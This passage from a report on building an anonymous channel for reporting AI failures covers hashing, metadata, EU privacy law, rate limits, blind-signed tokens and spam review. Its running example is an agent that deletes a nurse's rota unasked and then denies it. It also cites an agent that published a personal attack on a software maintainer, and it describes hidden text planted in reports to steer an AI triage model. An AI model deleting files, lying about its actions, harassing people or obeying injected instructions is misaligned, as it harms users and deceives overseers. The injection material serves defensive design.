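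The codes should be deleted soon after the key, since they still show which reports came from the same connection. Suppose the nurse's manager suspects that she reported from work, and sends a decoy report from the hospital's network on the same day. If the codes later leak, the manager can look for another report with the decoy's code, without needing the key.

Email addresses are even easier to guess. If the hospital has 600 staff with addresses in the same format, an attacker can hash them all in under a microsecond, and a list of 10 billion leaked addresses would take ten seconds. Longpre and colleagues list "one-way hashed reporter identifiers" among FLARE-AI's privacy protections and mention no key. If the identifier is an email address and the hash has no key, any recipient with a staff directory could recover the address. Two recipients could also compare hashes and find that the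 same person had written to both.

A key would fix this. But if the key changed daily, the operator couldn't recognise a reporter who returned the next morning, and if it lasted 60 days, a stolen key would leave every address exposed for 60 days. For contact details, it is simpler to use the random number that links a report to the separate store.

Hashing does work for secrets that nobody can guess. SecureDrop, an open-source system that news organisations use to receive documents from anonymous sources, gives each source a random seven-word codename to log in with. If the word list has 7,000 entries, there are about 8 × 10^26 possible codenames, and an attacker making a billion guesses a second would need 26 billion years to try them all. According to SecureDrop's *Threat Model*, the server stores only salted hashes of these codenames, made with a deliberately slow function called scrypt.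 The non-profit's withdrawal codes are also safe to hash because nobody can guess them.

### Conversation numbers and exact times

A conversation number is the label a developer's system gives to one chat or agent session. The developer stores it with the log and with the account that started the session, so finding the user takes a single search.

The same search lets the supplier verify the report. Anyone can fabricate a convincing transcript of an agent misbehaving, but the supplier can hardly dispute the report if it opens the numbered session and finds the request, the deletion and the denial.

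Giving the supplier this proof would also let it see whose session it was. Before deciding whether to do so, the non-profit can ask the supplier to search that week's logs for sessions in which the agent deleted a file unasked and then denied it. If the supplier finds several, it doesn't need the nurse's number. If it finds none and doubts the report, the non-profit can ask the nurse whether to send the number.

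An exact time can identify a session almost as well. Suppose the supplier's agent deletes 5,000 files a day across all its customers. A report that gives only the day could refer to any of those 5,000 deletions. Adding the hour narrows them to about 208, adding the minute to three or four, and adding the second almost always to one.

The time a report arrived can also expose the reporter, because the hospital may record which of its computers visited which websites. If the non-profit publishes that a report arrived at 7:41, and only one ward computer looked up the non-profit's site at 7:40, the IT desk can tell which computer the reporter probably used. SecureDrop's developers list this kind of attack among those on their own system, since someone could correlate lookups of a newspaper's tip page, use of the anonymity network Tor, and the arrival of submissions. Longpre and colleagues' sample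 report records its creation time to the millionth of a second, which is more precise than any reader needs.

Rounding the published time to the week removes most of this risk, provided nothing else reveals the time. Sequential record numbers reveal it, since report 1042 must have arrived between reports 1041 and 1043. Publishing each report as soon as it clears review also reveals it. Random record numbers and a monthly release in shuffled order avoid both problems.

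### Metadata in files

Most files carry data about their own history. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of EU privacy regulators, published its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), on when data counts as anonymous, for public comment. On the comment form, the EDPB warns that a file may contain the names of its author, the author's organisation, earlier authors, and the computer and network drive where it was saved. The EDPB publishes attachments unaltered, so contributors have to remove this data themselves. It is reasonable to expect that of a trade association submitting a position paper, but a nurse at the end of a shift will not know how to do it.

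Photographs can be worse, because they may contain GPS coordinates and the camera's serial number. EthicsPortal says it strips these from images, among other things, and removes the author and modification history from PDFs, after the file reaches its server but before storing it. Mascherari Press' *The first contact problem getting to SecureDrop* argues that sources should be able to inspect and remove metadata before they upload anything, in case the receiving organisation has been hacked. The non-profit's form can strip each file in the nurse's browser and show the result in the preview, and its server can repeat the process to catch anything the browser missed.

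Stripping the metadata from a file may destroy a little evidence, such as the creation date of a screenshot. The reporter can type the date into the form if it matters.

### Separate stores and permitted fields

If one database holds everything about a report, a break-in or a reviewer's careless export exposes all of it. The non-profit already keeps contact details apart from the reports. Reviewers' notes and spam scores need a third store, and each store should have its own password. The program that produces public data needs access only to the reports.

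SecureDrop's server stores submissions on disk only in encrypted form, and the key that decrypts them stays on a laptop that never connects to a network. This protects old reports much better than new ones. According to SecureDrop's threat model, someone who controls the running server can read new submissions as they arrive, and unencrypted copies may stay in the server's memory for up to 24 hours.

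SecureDrop also logs journalists and sources differently. The server keeps full access and error logs for the pages journalists use, but for the pages sources use, it keeps only logs of the Tor connection with the sensitive parts removed. The non-profit could copy this by recording every time a reviewer opens the nurse's report but nothing about how she reached the form.

To build a public export, a program can either copy the whole record and remove the fields known to be dangerous, or start with an empty file and copy in only the fields on a permitted list. The first method fails whenever someone adds a dangerous field and forgets to update the program. It could also fail with FLARE-AI's file format, whose linked-data version puts the reporter's email address in an author field and further down embeds a complete copy of the original report. A program that removed only the author field could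 still publish the address.

For the non-profit, the permitted list might be the product, type of flaw, kind of impact, region and week. Each should be a choice from a menu, since a free-text box can contain anything. The operator can use the test report for the preview to check the export too, by putting a distinctive nonsense word in every field not on the list and searching the export for those words.

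### Logs that suppliers keep

An operator that carefully deletes its own logs may overlook the ones other companies keep. The company that hosts the website may record every visitor's IP address. So may a content delivery network, which serves copies of pages from computers near the visitor, and an anti-spam service, which inspects each browser to decide whether a person is using it. SecureDrop's developers warn that visits to a newspaper's tip page may pass through a content delivery network and be logged there, even though the submission system itself runs over Tor. GlobaLeaks, which makes open-source whistleblowing software, points out that an email also leaves traces in several systems at both the sender's and the recipient's ends.

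According to its *Privacy Policy*, the AI Incident Database, an established AI reporting channel, automatically logs each visitor's network address, browser type and settings, the date and time of each request, and how the visitor used the site. The database may share personal information with companies that provide hosting, cloud services, email and web analytics. The policy gives no deadline for deleting the logs.

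People who submit incidents can give their name, which may then appear on a public leaderboard, or choose "Anonymous". Choosing "Anonymous" hides the name from other users, but the log may still hold the address the submission came from, so the submission is at best confidential in the sense used here. This hardly matters for most of the database's material, because someone who sends in a link to a newspaper article has little to fear, but the nurse would be taking a much bigger risk under the same policy.

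Whistleblowing systems have the opposite default. GlobaLeaks' *Application security* describes software designed to avoid logging metadata that could identify a whistleblower and to hide their network address with Tor. Tor passes traffic through several computers, so the server doesn't receive the original address. GlobaLeaks' *Threat model* rates a connection over Tor as high security and an ordinary encrypted web connection as medium.

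A public channel can't require Tor, because most people have never used it and the hospital might notice it on a work computer. The non-profit can offer a Tor address as an option and, at the top of the ordinary form, advise people to use their own phone and a mobile connection, not their employer's network. It can also leave out external analytics, fonts and anti-spam scripts, and ask its host to switch off access logs or delete them within a day. If the host refuses, the non-profit should find another one or tell reporters how long the host keeps the logs.

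### Pseudonymised reports under EU law

In *pseudonymised* data, codes replace identities, but somebody still holds the information that links the two. The nurse's report stays pseudonymised as long as the non-profit keeps her email address in a separate store. Whether EU privacy law still applies to the coded report depends partly on who has it.

In the leading case, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without telling the commenters that it would. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on 4 September 2025 that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone, because a recipient may have no way to identify the people behind it (summarised in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). But the duty to tell people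 who the recipients of their data will be depends on whether the collector could identify them when it collected the data. The non-profit must therefore tell the nurse that it may forward her report to the supplier, even if the supplier could not identify her.

In this case the supplier probably could, because it has the logs. The EDPB's draft guidelines deal with this situation in several places:

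- If an organisation is reasonably likely to pass data to someone who may be able to identify the person, the data is personal for both of them. Deleting the nurse's address would not take her report outside the law if the non-profit then sent it to a supplier that could find her session.
- A contract forbidding the supplier to identify reporters doesn't count as a legal prohibition. It can supplement technical measures such as removing the session number, but can't replace them.
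- A company that processes data on the operator's behalf, such as a web host, has to treat it as personal if it is personal for the operator.
- An operator should not describe data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" while people are still identifiable.

The guidelines also treat easily reversed pseudonyms as clearly personal data, which covers an unkeyed hash of an IPv4 address. The EDPB's separate draft on pseudonymisation calls for keyed hashes or encryption with sufficiently random secrets, according to PPC Land's *European data regulators release updated pseudonymisation guidelines for 2025*. The EDPB was still working on that draft in February 2026, as Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* reports.

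The law may change. National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026) quotes a European Commission proposal under which information would not become personal for its holder merely because a later recipient could identify someone. For the non-profit, that would reverse the first point in the list. The EDPB and the EU's data-protection supervisor objected that the proposal went further than the court had. The member states agreed their position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that their position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation. The Council must then negotiate with the European Parliament. Until the law is settled, an operator in the EU is safest treating every individual report as personal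 data.

### Court orders and public-records requests

The data a court order can obtain depends largely on when the order arrives. On the afternoon the nurse files her report, the non-profit has her email address, her session number, the exact time, the hash of her network address and the key to that hash. It deletes the key by the next morning. After seven days it keeps only the week of the report instead of the exact time, and within 60 days it deletes the email address, session number and notes. An order in the fourth month would obtain the product, the week and the edited text.

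*Designing the next generation of SecureDrop* (2025) describes how the authorities can bypass a journalist by getting call records from a phone company or message records from an email provider. A reviewer who phones the nurse creates a call record that the non-profit can't delete. In American leak cases, the authorities have secretly obtained such data from outside companies. SecureDrop tries to keep those companies out of the process so that any order has to go to the news organisation, which can contest it.

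Contesting an order takes money and preparation. SecureDrop's threat model assumes an organisation that is ready to resist every demand to unmask a source, which would be hard for a non-profit with two reviewers. The non-profit should at least find a lawyer before it opens and publish a commitment to disclose only what the law compels and to warn the reporter first where that is legal. The AI Incident Database's policy is more permissive, allowing disclosure when the operator believes in good faith that it is necessary to protect its property or avoid legal liability. The software also needs a way to block deletion of a single record while still deleting others on schedule, because an order may forbid the non-profit to delete the nurse's data.

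Public-records laws mainly affect channels that government bodies run. The EDPB warns people who use its comment form that somebody may request their submission under the EU's rules on access to documents. California exempted SB 53 reports from its public-records law, but other public channels may not be exempt. A private non-profit is usually outside these laws, but if it forwards a report to a public agency, people may be able to request the agency's copy. The non-profit should therefore send agencies the same reduced version it would be willing to publish, unless the agency needs more and can point to an exemption.

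## Limiting submissions without identifying people

A simple script can fill in the non-profit's form 27,000 times in a day. At 4 minutes of sorting each, those reports would occupy both reviewers for more than five months. Capping the number of reports per person would require the server to recognise returning senders, which an anonymous channel must not be able to do. Operators instead limit things such as network addresses, computing time or email accounts, though each of these limits still lets in some attackers and blocks some honest reporters.

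### Token buckets

The standard way to apply a rate limit is the *token bucket*. The server stores a number of tokens for each source. Each report uses one, and the server adds new ones at a fixed rate until the bucket is full. When the bucket is empty, the server refuses or delays the next report. Over *t* hours, a source that starts with a full bucket can send at most *capacity* + *rate* × *t* reports.

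Suppose each bucket holds three tokens and the server adds one an hour. One source can send up to 3 + 24 = 27 reports in a day. The source is normally a network address, which the non-profit stores only as a keyed hash with a new key each day. Changing the key at midnight also refills every bucket, so someone could send three reports at 23:59 and three more a minute later.

An attacker with 1,000 addresses can send 27,000 reports a day without exceeding the limit, and attackers can rent addresses on other people's home connections. The limit can also block genuine reports from the hospital, because all its staff reach the internet through one address. If the agent deletes rotas on several wards, the nurse might report it at 7:05, a porter at 7:10 and a doctor at 7:20. The server would then refuse a report from a second nurse at 7:30. She could try again at 8:05, when the bucket has a whole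 token again, but by then she may be with a patient.

A stricter limit makes this worse. If each address could send only one report per day, the attacker could still send 1,000 a day, as many as the channel normally receives in a month, while the entire hospital could send one.

Mobile networks often put many customers behind one address, so the nurse may share one even if she uses her own phone. Mozilla (2026), which makes the Firefox browser, notes that limits per address can block people who use a VPN, a service that routes many customers' traffic through its own addresses. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) expects AI agents' traffic to come from a small range of addresses too, so blocking one abusive agent could block everyone on the same platform. With the newer IPv6 addresses, by contrast, a single household usually controls an enormous block, so the server should count the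 whole block as one source.

### Other things to limit

| Method | Cost to an honest reporter | Cost to an attacker | Information revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily keyed hash of the address | None, unless others share the address | Renting more addresses | Which of that day's reports share a connection |
| Puzzle for humans | Seconds or minutes; impossible for some people | $1 per thousand or less | Often browser details, to the puzzle's supplier |
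| Computational puzzle | Ten seconds, or longer on an old device | One processor core for every 8,640 reports a day | Nothing |
| Email confirmation | A minute or two, and an email account | Very little with a private domain | An email address, and a record at the email provider |
| Account | A few minutes and a password | Depends on what sign-up requires | Every report the person has sent, linked together |
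| Anonymous token | None for people who already hold one | Collecting or buying tokens | That an accepted issuer vouched for the reporter |

CAPTCHAs are puzzles that programs supposedly can't solve, such as picking out the traffic lights in a photograph. By 2010, human solutions were already being sold for as little as $1 per thousand, according to *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026), a proposal for showing websites that a person is behind a browser. At that price, solving the puzzles for 27,000 false reports would cost $27. Attackers now hardly need human solvers. Porcelli cites *Broken Gates* (2026), which tested seven solving services and six AI agents and found puzzle-based defences broadly ineffective. Agents still fail some tests that require a believable record of actions on the page, but one adaptive solver recovered within months of each new defence. The puzzles have also become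 harder for people.

A computational puzzle limits submissions by making the sender's device do work before each report. The server sends a random value, and the browser tries one number after another until a hash of the value and the number begins with, say, 22 zeros in binary. This takes about 4.2 million attempts on average, or ten seconds on a phone that makes 420,000 a second, and the server can check the answer with a single hash. An attacker's processor core working at the same speed could solve 8,640 puzzles a day. To hold that core to 27 reports a day, each puzzle would have to take 53 minutes, and no honest reporter would wait that long. A graphics card that computes a billion hashes a second could solve about 20 million of the 22-zero puzzles a day. Functions that need a lot of memory, such as scrypt, narrow the gap between phones and specialised hardware but do not close it. Computational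 puzzles can therefore slow a low-budget flood, but they won't stop an attacker who is willing to pay for hardware.

Mozilla counts email addresses as naturally scarce. That is reasonable for accounts at large providers that ask for a phone number, but anyone who owns a domain name can create as many addresses as they like. Email confirmation would also require the nurse to give an address, even though the non-profit had promised that contact details were optional. Requiring her to create an account on the reporting channel would be worse, since a single leak or court order could expose everything she had ever reported.

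### How a blind-signed token works

An *anonymous token* is a digital voucher that a server can check but cannot trace to the person who received it. It relies on a *blind signature*, in which an issuer signs a number without seeing it.

In an example with tiny numbers, the issuer publishes the number 55 and a rule for checking signatures. A signature on a number is valid if the signature's cube, divided by 55, leaves that number as the remainder. Finding signatures requires the factors of the published number. Anyone can factor 55, but real systems use numbers of about 617 digits.

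1. The nurse's browser picks a random serial number, 8, and a random blinding number, 3. It multiplies 8 by 3³ to get 216, which leaves a remainder of 51 when divided by 55. It sends only the 51.
2. The issuer checks that she qualifies, for example by asking her to log in, and that she hasn't used up her allowance. It records that she has taken one token and signs 51. The signature is 6, because 6³ is 216, which leaves 51.
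3. Her browser divides 6 by the blinding number, 3, and gets 2. This is a valid signature on her serial number, because 2³ is 8. The token is the pair (8, 2), and the issuer has seen neither number.
4. When she sends her report, the browser attaches the token. The non-profit checks the signature, confirms that 8 is not on its list of used serial numbers, accepts the report and adds 8 to the list.
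5. If she tries to use the token again, the server finds 8 on the list and rejects it. Once the issuer changes its key, old tokens expire and the non-profit can delete the list.

If the issuer gives each person three tokens a month, nobody can send more than three reports a month with their own tokens, whatever address they use. The issuer knows who took tokens but not what they reported, and the non-profit receives the reports without the senders' names.

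The issuer and the non-profit could not link the report to the nurse by comparing their records. The issuer has 51 and 6 next to the nurse's name, and the non-profit has 8 and 2 next to the report. But a serial number of 27 with a blinding number of 2 would also have produced 51, since 27 × 2³ is 216 as well. Every token the non-profit has received fits every entry in the issuer's records equally well. This protection does not depend on any calculation being hard. According to *Late binding with PQ privacy* (Patton, 2026), a future quantum computer could forge such tokens but could not link them to the people who received them.

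In real systems, the issuer signs a scrambled form of the serial number, because otherwise anyone could forge a token by choosing a signature, cubing it and using the result as the serial number. In Cloudflare's tests, the issuer took only 2.69 milliseconds to sign a token, and the receiving server took 0.037 milliseconds to check one.

### Who has to be trusted

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published specifications for such tokens, called Privacy Pass, in June 2024. *The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024) separates three jobs. An *attester* checks something about the person, an *issuer* signs the tokens, and an *origin*, here the non-profit, accepts them. The origin has to trust the issuer to sign only for people who have passed the check, and the person has to trust the attester not to reveal what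 it has learned about them.

One organisation can do all three jobs, but Davidson and colleagues warn that if it does, it should not use checks that identify people, such as logging in to an account. People must also either wait between collecting a token and spending it, or hide their IP address with a service such as Tor. This requirement is a serious obstacle for the non-profit because it receives only about 1.4 reports an hour. If the nurse collects a token at 7:38 and spends it at 7:41, she is probably the only person who did both in those three minutes. Most people who report a failure will do so once, soon after it happens, and will have no saved tokens.

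A separate issuer helps only if its tokens work on many sites. If they work only on the reporting channel, the attester can infer that anyone who asks for one is about to file a report. A nurses' union could avoid this by automatically sending three tokens a month to every member's phone. The non-profit would still learn that the reporter belonged to the union, unless it also accepted tokens from other groups and couldn't tell which group a token came from.

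The issuer could also cheat by signing unlimited tokens for a friend, or by signing each member's tokens with a different key so that the key identifies the member. Browsers can prevent the second by accepting only a key that the issuer has published for everyone. Several members could give all their tokens to one person, which Davidson and colleagues call a hoarding attack. People also sell their access. Porcelli mentions that users rented out their keys on Idena, a system that checked people were human using tests everyone took at the same time.

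Some existing systems could act as issuers. Since 2022, Apple devices have been able to obtain tokens if Apple confirms that they are genuine. A channel that required these tokens would exclude anyone without an Apple device. Mozilla also objects that the approach gives manufacturers control over which hardware and software people can use on the web.

Porcelli suggests using the digital identity wallets that EU countries must offer by December 2026. An issuer would check that someone holds a government-issued identity without asking for their name, and give them a fixed number of blind-signed tokens. But the current wallet design lets a person create several pseudonyms at the same issuer and collect a new allowance of tokens with each one. A government that ran the issuer, or obtained its records, could also find out who had collected tokens, though not where they used them. That may deter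 people from reporting failures in government systems.

### Newer credentials

With single-use tokens, the issuer must make a new signature for every report. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specifies an anonymous rate-limited credential (ARC), which can be used up to a fixed number of times and is designed so that no one can link the uses. In Cloudflare's tests, an issuer took about 1.35 milliseconds to produce one credential good for 1,000 uses, compared with 99 milliseconds for 1,000 single-use tokens of a fast type.

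The IETF group stopped work on ARC on 22 July 2026. According to the document history of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026), the group could not find an attractive version that would prevent a quantum computer from linking uses of the same credential. This weakness matters more for a reporting channel than for most websites, because someone who copied the non-profit's records today could use a quantum computer years later to find out which reports came from the same person.

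*Anonymous credit tokens* (ACT) hold a hidden balance. The server can check that the balance is high enough, and then raise or lower it, without seeing the amount. Patton finds that the current version would remain unlinkable, but the specification, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026), is still an individual draft. In principle, a channel could reduce the allowance of someone who sends abusive reports without learning who they are. But the server returns the updated credential when the report arrives, which may be days before a reviewer reads it.

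The most promising design for the nurse is PACT, which Mozilla is developing with Cloudflare, Google's Chrome team and others. Services she already uses, such as a shop where she has an account, would give her browser endorsements during ordinary use. She could later exchange one for a credential at a site she had never visited. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) describes the underlying protocol, in which the new site learns only that one of the services it trusts has endorsed her. She would therefore have an endorsement before anything went wrong, and getting it would not show that she meant to report anything. However, the site can't tell a strong endorsement from a weak one, so it has to give everyone the starting allowance that suits the weakest. So far, PACT exists only as early drafts.

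Much of the other research aims at speed. In *STAR* (Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2026), protected hardware on the server enforces the limit and handles about 13,900 requests a second per processor core. The non-profit gets about 33 reports a day, so it doesn't need that speed. Akama and colleagues also assume that something else has already stopped people from registering more than once. Preventing repeat registration is the hardest part for an anonymous channel, and even with better cryptography, some organisation still has to check for it.

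### Tor users, assistive technology and AI agents

Tor users share a limited set of IP addresses, so per-address limits affect them most. Privacy Pass began in 2018 to spare them repeated CAPTCHAs. The non-profit's own Tor address would make the problem worse, because the server receives no visitor IP addresses there. An ordinary token bucket would treat everyone who used it as one source and block them all after three reports in total. The Tor address therefore needs its own, larger allowance.

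Screen readers cannot read picture puzzles aloud, and the usual audio alternative excludes people who are both deaf and blind. Some sites replace puzzles with a score based on the browser's settings and the visitor's behaviour, but this can misjudge someone who uses a keyboard or voice control instead of a mouse. Cloudflare notes that even a browser's reading mode can alter these signals enough to stop a page from displaying. The reporter's device solves a computational puzzle automatically, so this kind is the easiest to make accessible. The page should announce in text that the puzzle is running, and it should not time out on a slow device.

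AI agents also undermine tests that check whether a sender is human. If a channel accepts reports from agents, such a test will reject an honest agent that identifies itself but may admit a dishonest one that solves the puzzle. It makes more sense to limit the number of reports from whoever is responsible for the agent. Under both PACT and Porcelli's proposal, an agent can use its user's allowance, so someone running ten agents can send no more reports than someone with none.

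Agents without such a user could submit through a separate entrance where their platform signs each request, and the non-profit could limit submissions from each platform. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (IETF draft, April 2026) describes how to limit requests from individual agents within a platform without identifying the agents. According to the draft, operators could not then ban a particular agent or audit its behaviour. The implementation it describes uses ARC, which the IETF has since abandoned.

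### Settings for the non-profit

The non-profit should not require anonymous tokens yet, because few of its reporters would have a suitable one. It can use token buckets and an occasional computational puzzle to limit submissions. Instead of rejecting reports that exceed these limits, it can review them later.

| Situation | What happens |
|---|---|
| Up to three reports from one address, plus one more each hour | Main queue |
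| Further reports from that address | Slower queue |
| Reports through the Tor address | Main queue for the first 20 a day in total, then slower queue |
| More than 200 reports in a day from all sources | Ten-second computational puzzle for everyone; further reports join the slower queue |
| Reports from AI agents through their own entrance | Separate queue, with a limit for each platform |
| Urgent reports | Read first, with a separate allowance |

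Two reviewers could sort at most 240 reports in a day, at 4 minutes each, so the figure of 200 is close to their limit. An attacker with 1,000 addresses would reach it within minutes, but so might reports of a real failure, such as a bad update to a product that millions of people use. Discarding the excess would destroy the best evidence of such a failure on the day it was most useful.

The excess reports take up little space if the server initially accepts only text. At 5 kilobytes each, 27,000 reports take up 135 megabytes, whereas a 20-megabyte attachment with each would bring the total to 540 gigabytes. Reporters in the slower queue can use their withdrawal code to add attachments later. Reviewers should spend at least an hour a day on this queue, enough to sort 15 reports, even when the main queue is full. They should try to reach every report within three weeks, because a supplier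 that keeps its logs for 30 days would then have nine days left to find the relevant log.

The form can identify urgent reports by asking whether anyone is in danger now or is likely to be within days. Urgent reports need their own token bucket, so that a hospital's ordinary reports can't use up its allowance for urgent ones. Urgent reports beyond that allowance should go to the front of the slower queue. An attacker can also mark reports as urgent, and spending even ten seconds on each of 27,000 such reports would take 75 hours. Because an attack like this could delay the response, and because the office is closed at night, the form should also tell anyone in immediate danger to call the emergency services.

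Reporters need to know what has happened to their report, but an error message about too many submissions could expose a colleague. Suppose the nurse's manager opens the form at the hospital and sends test reports until the server rejects one. If the bucket was full at the start, the fourth report would fail. If the third fails, someone else at the hospital has sent a report within the past three hours, the time an empty bucket takes to refill. The confirmation screen should therefore look the same for both queues. It should say that the non-profit has stored the report, that a reviewer normally reads reports within a few days but may take three weeks at busy times, and that the reporter can check progress with the withdrawal code. The progress page should show only whether a reviewer has read the report, not which queue it joined or why.

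## Screening out spam, false reports and abuse

Rate limits can slow a surge of reports, but they won't stop a single false one. Genuine reports can also overwhelm a small operator. When FLARE-AI opened in July 2026, Rumman Chowdhury, the founder of Humane Intelligence, told WIRED that it could be useful (Knight, 2026, *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*). But she warned that such schemes often have to manage large numbers of reports, many of which may not be serious, and that they need credible, authoritative organisations behind them.

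Some public channels on political subjects have received almost nothing but junk. In May 2024 Utah's state auditor opened an online form for complaints about breaches of a law restricting transgender people's use of toilets in public buildings. About a week later, the Associated Press reported that the form had received more than 10,000 submissions, none of which seemed legitimate.

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal net-neutrality rules. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies generated about 8.5 million fake comments supporting the repeal. Another 9.3 million opposing it used invented identities, and one 19-year-old student sent most of those with automated software.

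A channel for AI failures will probably attract less hostility than either of these did. But a language model can now cheaply write thousands of differently worded reports, which are harder to spot than copies of one form letter.

### Seven kinds of unwanted report

| Kind | Example | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | An advertisement for scheduling software | It describes no failure | Reject |
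| Honest mistake | A colleague deleted the rota and the nurse blamed the agent | The supplier's log | Explain and close |
| Staged failure | Someone coaxes the agent into deleting a file, then reports it | Earlier messages in the conversation | Keep, and label as provoked |
| Coordinated flood | A script sends 27,000 invented deletions | Similar timing, wording or structure | Group, then read a sample |
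| Attack on a competitor | A rival supplier pays people to report the agent | Details that match no log | Check before publishing anything |
| Harassment | A "report" that is really about a named IT manager | It is mostly about the person | Remove the name, or reject |
| Text aimed at an AI reviewer | A hidden line that orders the software to mark the report urgent | Hidden text, or instructions in the description | Have a person read it |

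Reports of staged failures are hard to screen because they are partly true. Some of the posts that Dai and colleagues collected from the ChatGPT flattery episode of April 2025 showed answers that users had deliberately elicited, including some that raised real safety concerns. Such posts don't show how often ordinary users would encounter the problem, but they may reveal a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The non-profit should therefore ask reporters on the form whether they were trying to make the system fail, and count staged failures separately.

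False reports filed to harm a competitor can look exactly like the pattern the channel exists to find. Thirty reports of deleted rotas in the week of an update could come from thirty hospitals or from one rival company. The supplier can find out which by searching its logs, and in this case it has a strong incentive to. If it refuses and the non-profit can't reproduce the failure, the number of reports alone is weak evidence.

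Harassment may also come from AI agents. *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Chen, 2026), a post on the blog of a company that sells AI receptionists, describes an agent that reacted to a software maintainer's routine decision about some code. It worked for 36 hours and then published an attack of about 2,000 words accusing him of insecurity and discrimination. Such an agent could just as easily have sent its accusations to a reporting channel. An article archived by the AI Incident Database raises the possibility that people will send large numbers of agents to call centres to waste the staff's time. Reviewers who answer every follow-up message could have their time wasted in the same way.

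### What a filter catches and what it loses

Suppose that 50 of the non-profit's 1,000 monthly reports describe a real failure that it doesn't already know about. It installs a filter that passes 90 per cent of these and 10 per cent of the other 950. The filter passes 45 + 95 = 140 reports, of which only 32 per cent are real and new. It holds back 860, including five of the 50. A vendor could truthfully call this filter 90 per cent accurate, because it sorts 900 of the 1,000 reports correctly.

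The result is disappointing because of the *base rate*, the share of all reports that are real and new. When that share is 5 per cent, the other reports outnumber the real, new ones by 19 to 1, so wrongly accepting a small fraction of them lets through more reports than correctly accepting most of the real, new ones.

The table compares this filter with alternatives. The last column divides the two reviewers' 19,200 minutes a month among the reports that pass, assuming nobody looks at the rest.

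| Filter | Reports passed | Real and new | Real ones lost | Minutes for each report passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 0 | 19 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 10% | 140 | 45 | 5 | 137 |
| Stricter: catches 70%, wrongly flags 2% | 54 | 35 | 15 | 356 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 10%, after 27,000 false reports arrive | 2,840 | 45 | 5 | 7 |

In an ordinary month, the reviewers can avoid losing the five because they have time to spend four minutes on each of the 1,000 reports and about 109 more on each of the 140 that look promising. The non-profit should therefore use the filter to decide which reports people read first, but leave rejections to people. After an attack like the one in the last row, a quick look at every report would take both reviewers nearly six months. They would then have to rely on the filter, group similar reports and read samples from each group.

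Reading a random sample of the reports the filter held back is a useful check, but a small sample can easily mislead. If reviewers read 100 of the 860, they have about a 54 per cent chance of finding none of the five real reports. If they repeat this every month and the filter keeps holding back five real reports each time, the chance of finding none in six months is only about 2 per cent.

The five lost reports are also unlikely to be a random selection. A filter trained on reports that reviewers have accepted will tend to reject those that don't resemble them, such as reports of a new type of failure or accounts by people writing in a second language. A filter could easily have rejected the early Reddit posts about ChatGPT and "spiritual delusions" as the ramblings of disturbed people, and some of the affected users might well have written that way. If a filter rejects every report of one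 kind, reviewers never see the examples they would need to notice the pattern.

This is the main argument against a strict filter, and it also applies to human reviewers, who shouldn't reject a report only because it sounds implausible. The non-profit could also set aside two hours a week for the reports that least resemble any others. At four minutes each, that is enough time for about 30 reports, though most will be nonsense.

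### A review procedure

The non-profit could handle each report in six steps:

1. Software puts the reports in order, with urgent ones first, and a reviewer takes a quick look at each.
2. The software suggests possible duplicates, and the reviewer links those that match.
3. For a serious or promising report, a reviewer tries to reproduce the failure or asks the supplier to check its logs.
4. A person decides whether to accept, edit, hold back, forward or reject the report.
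5. That person records a reason from a fixed list.
6. The reporter or the developer can appeal, and the other reviewer decides.

If a language model sorts the reports, it receives its instructions and the reports as one stream of text, so a sentence in a report can work as an instruction. Someone might write "this report is verified and urgent" in white letters on a white background. If the model reads many reports together, a hidden line in one could tell it to mark all the others as spam. The non-profit can't discard every report that contains such text, because anyone reporting this type of attack has to quote it. For example, if the nurse had found a line of hidden text in a shift request and quoted it in her report, the filter would have discarded the report.

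Limiting what the model can do is safer. It should read one report at a time and choose only from preset urgency levels and failure types. It should have no tools and no power to reject, forward or publish reports. An attacker who fools it then moves one report up or down the queue. The software should also show the reviewer any hidden text.

The non-profit should count an event once even if several people report it, as when the nurse and a porter both report the same lost rota. If nurses at two hospitals each lose a rota to the same agent, those are two events, but linking them is valuable because they may share a flaw. To find duplicates, the software can compare product, week and type of failure before it compares the wording. It will probably find many, because a flaw reported to several organisations may reach the non-profit by several routes.

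The reason for each decision might come from a fixed list: reproduced, confirmed by the supplier, accepted but unverified, duplicate, too little information, outside the channel's scope, contradicted by the logs, or abuse. The reporter can use her withdrawal code to read the decision and the reason. "Too little information" is the most useful reason to give her, since she may be able to supply what is missing.

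She should have 30 days to appeal, because the non-profit deletes its spam scores 30 days after a decision, and what happened is harder to reconstruct without them. The supplier needs a right of appeal as well. Before the non-profit publishes an account of a single case, it could give the supplier 14 days to produce evidence against the account, such as a log that records the nurse's colleague deleting the file. The supplier should not be able to block publication merely by objecting.

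An outside appeal can take months, as it did in a dispute over curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In February 2026 a reporter challenged the project's decision that a bug was not a security vulnerability. The case went to MITRE, which handles disputes over CVE numbers. MITRE asked the curl volunteers for their reasons three times, and each time they linked to the same public discussion, which saved them from having to reconstruct their decision. MITRE upheld the decision on 24 June, more than four months after the challenge. A reporter worried about a continuing danger would need an answer much sooner.

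### How the AI Incident Database reviews submissions

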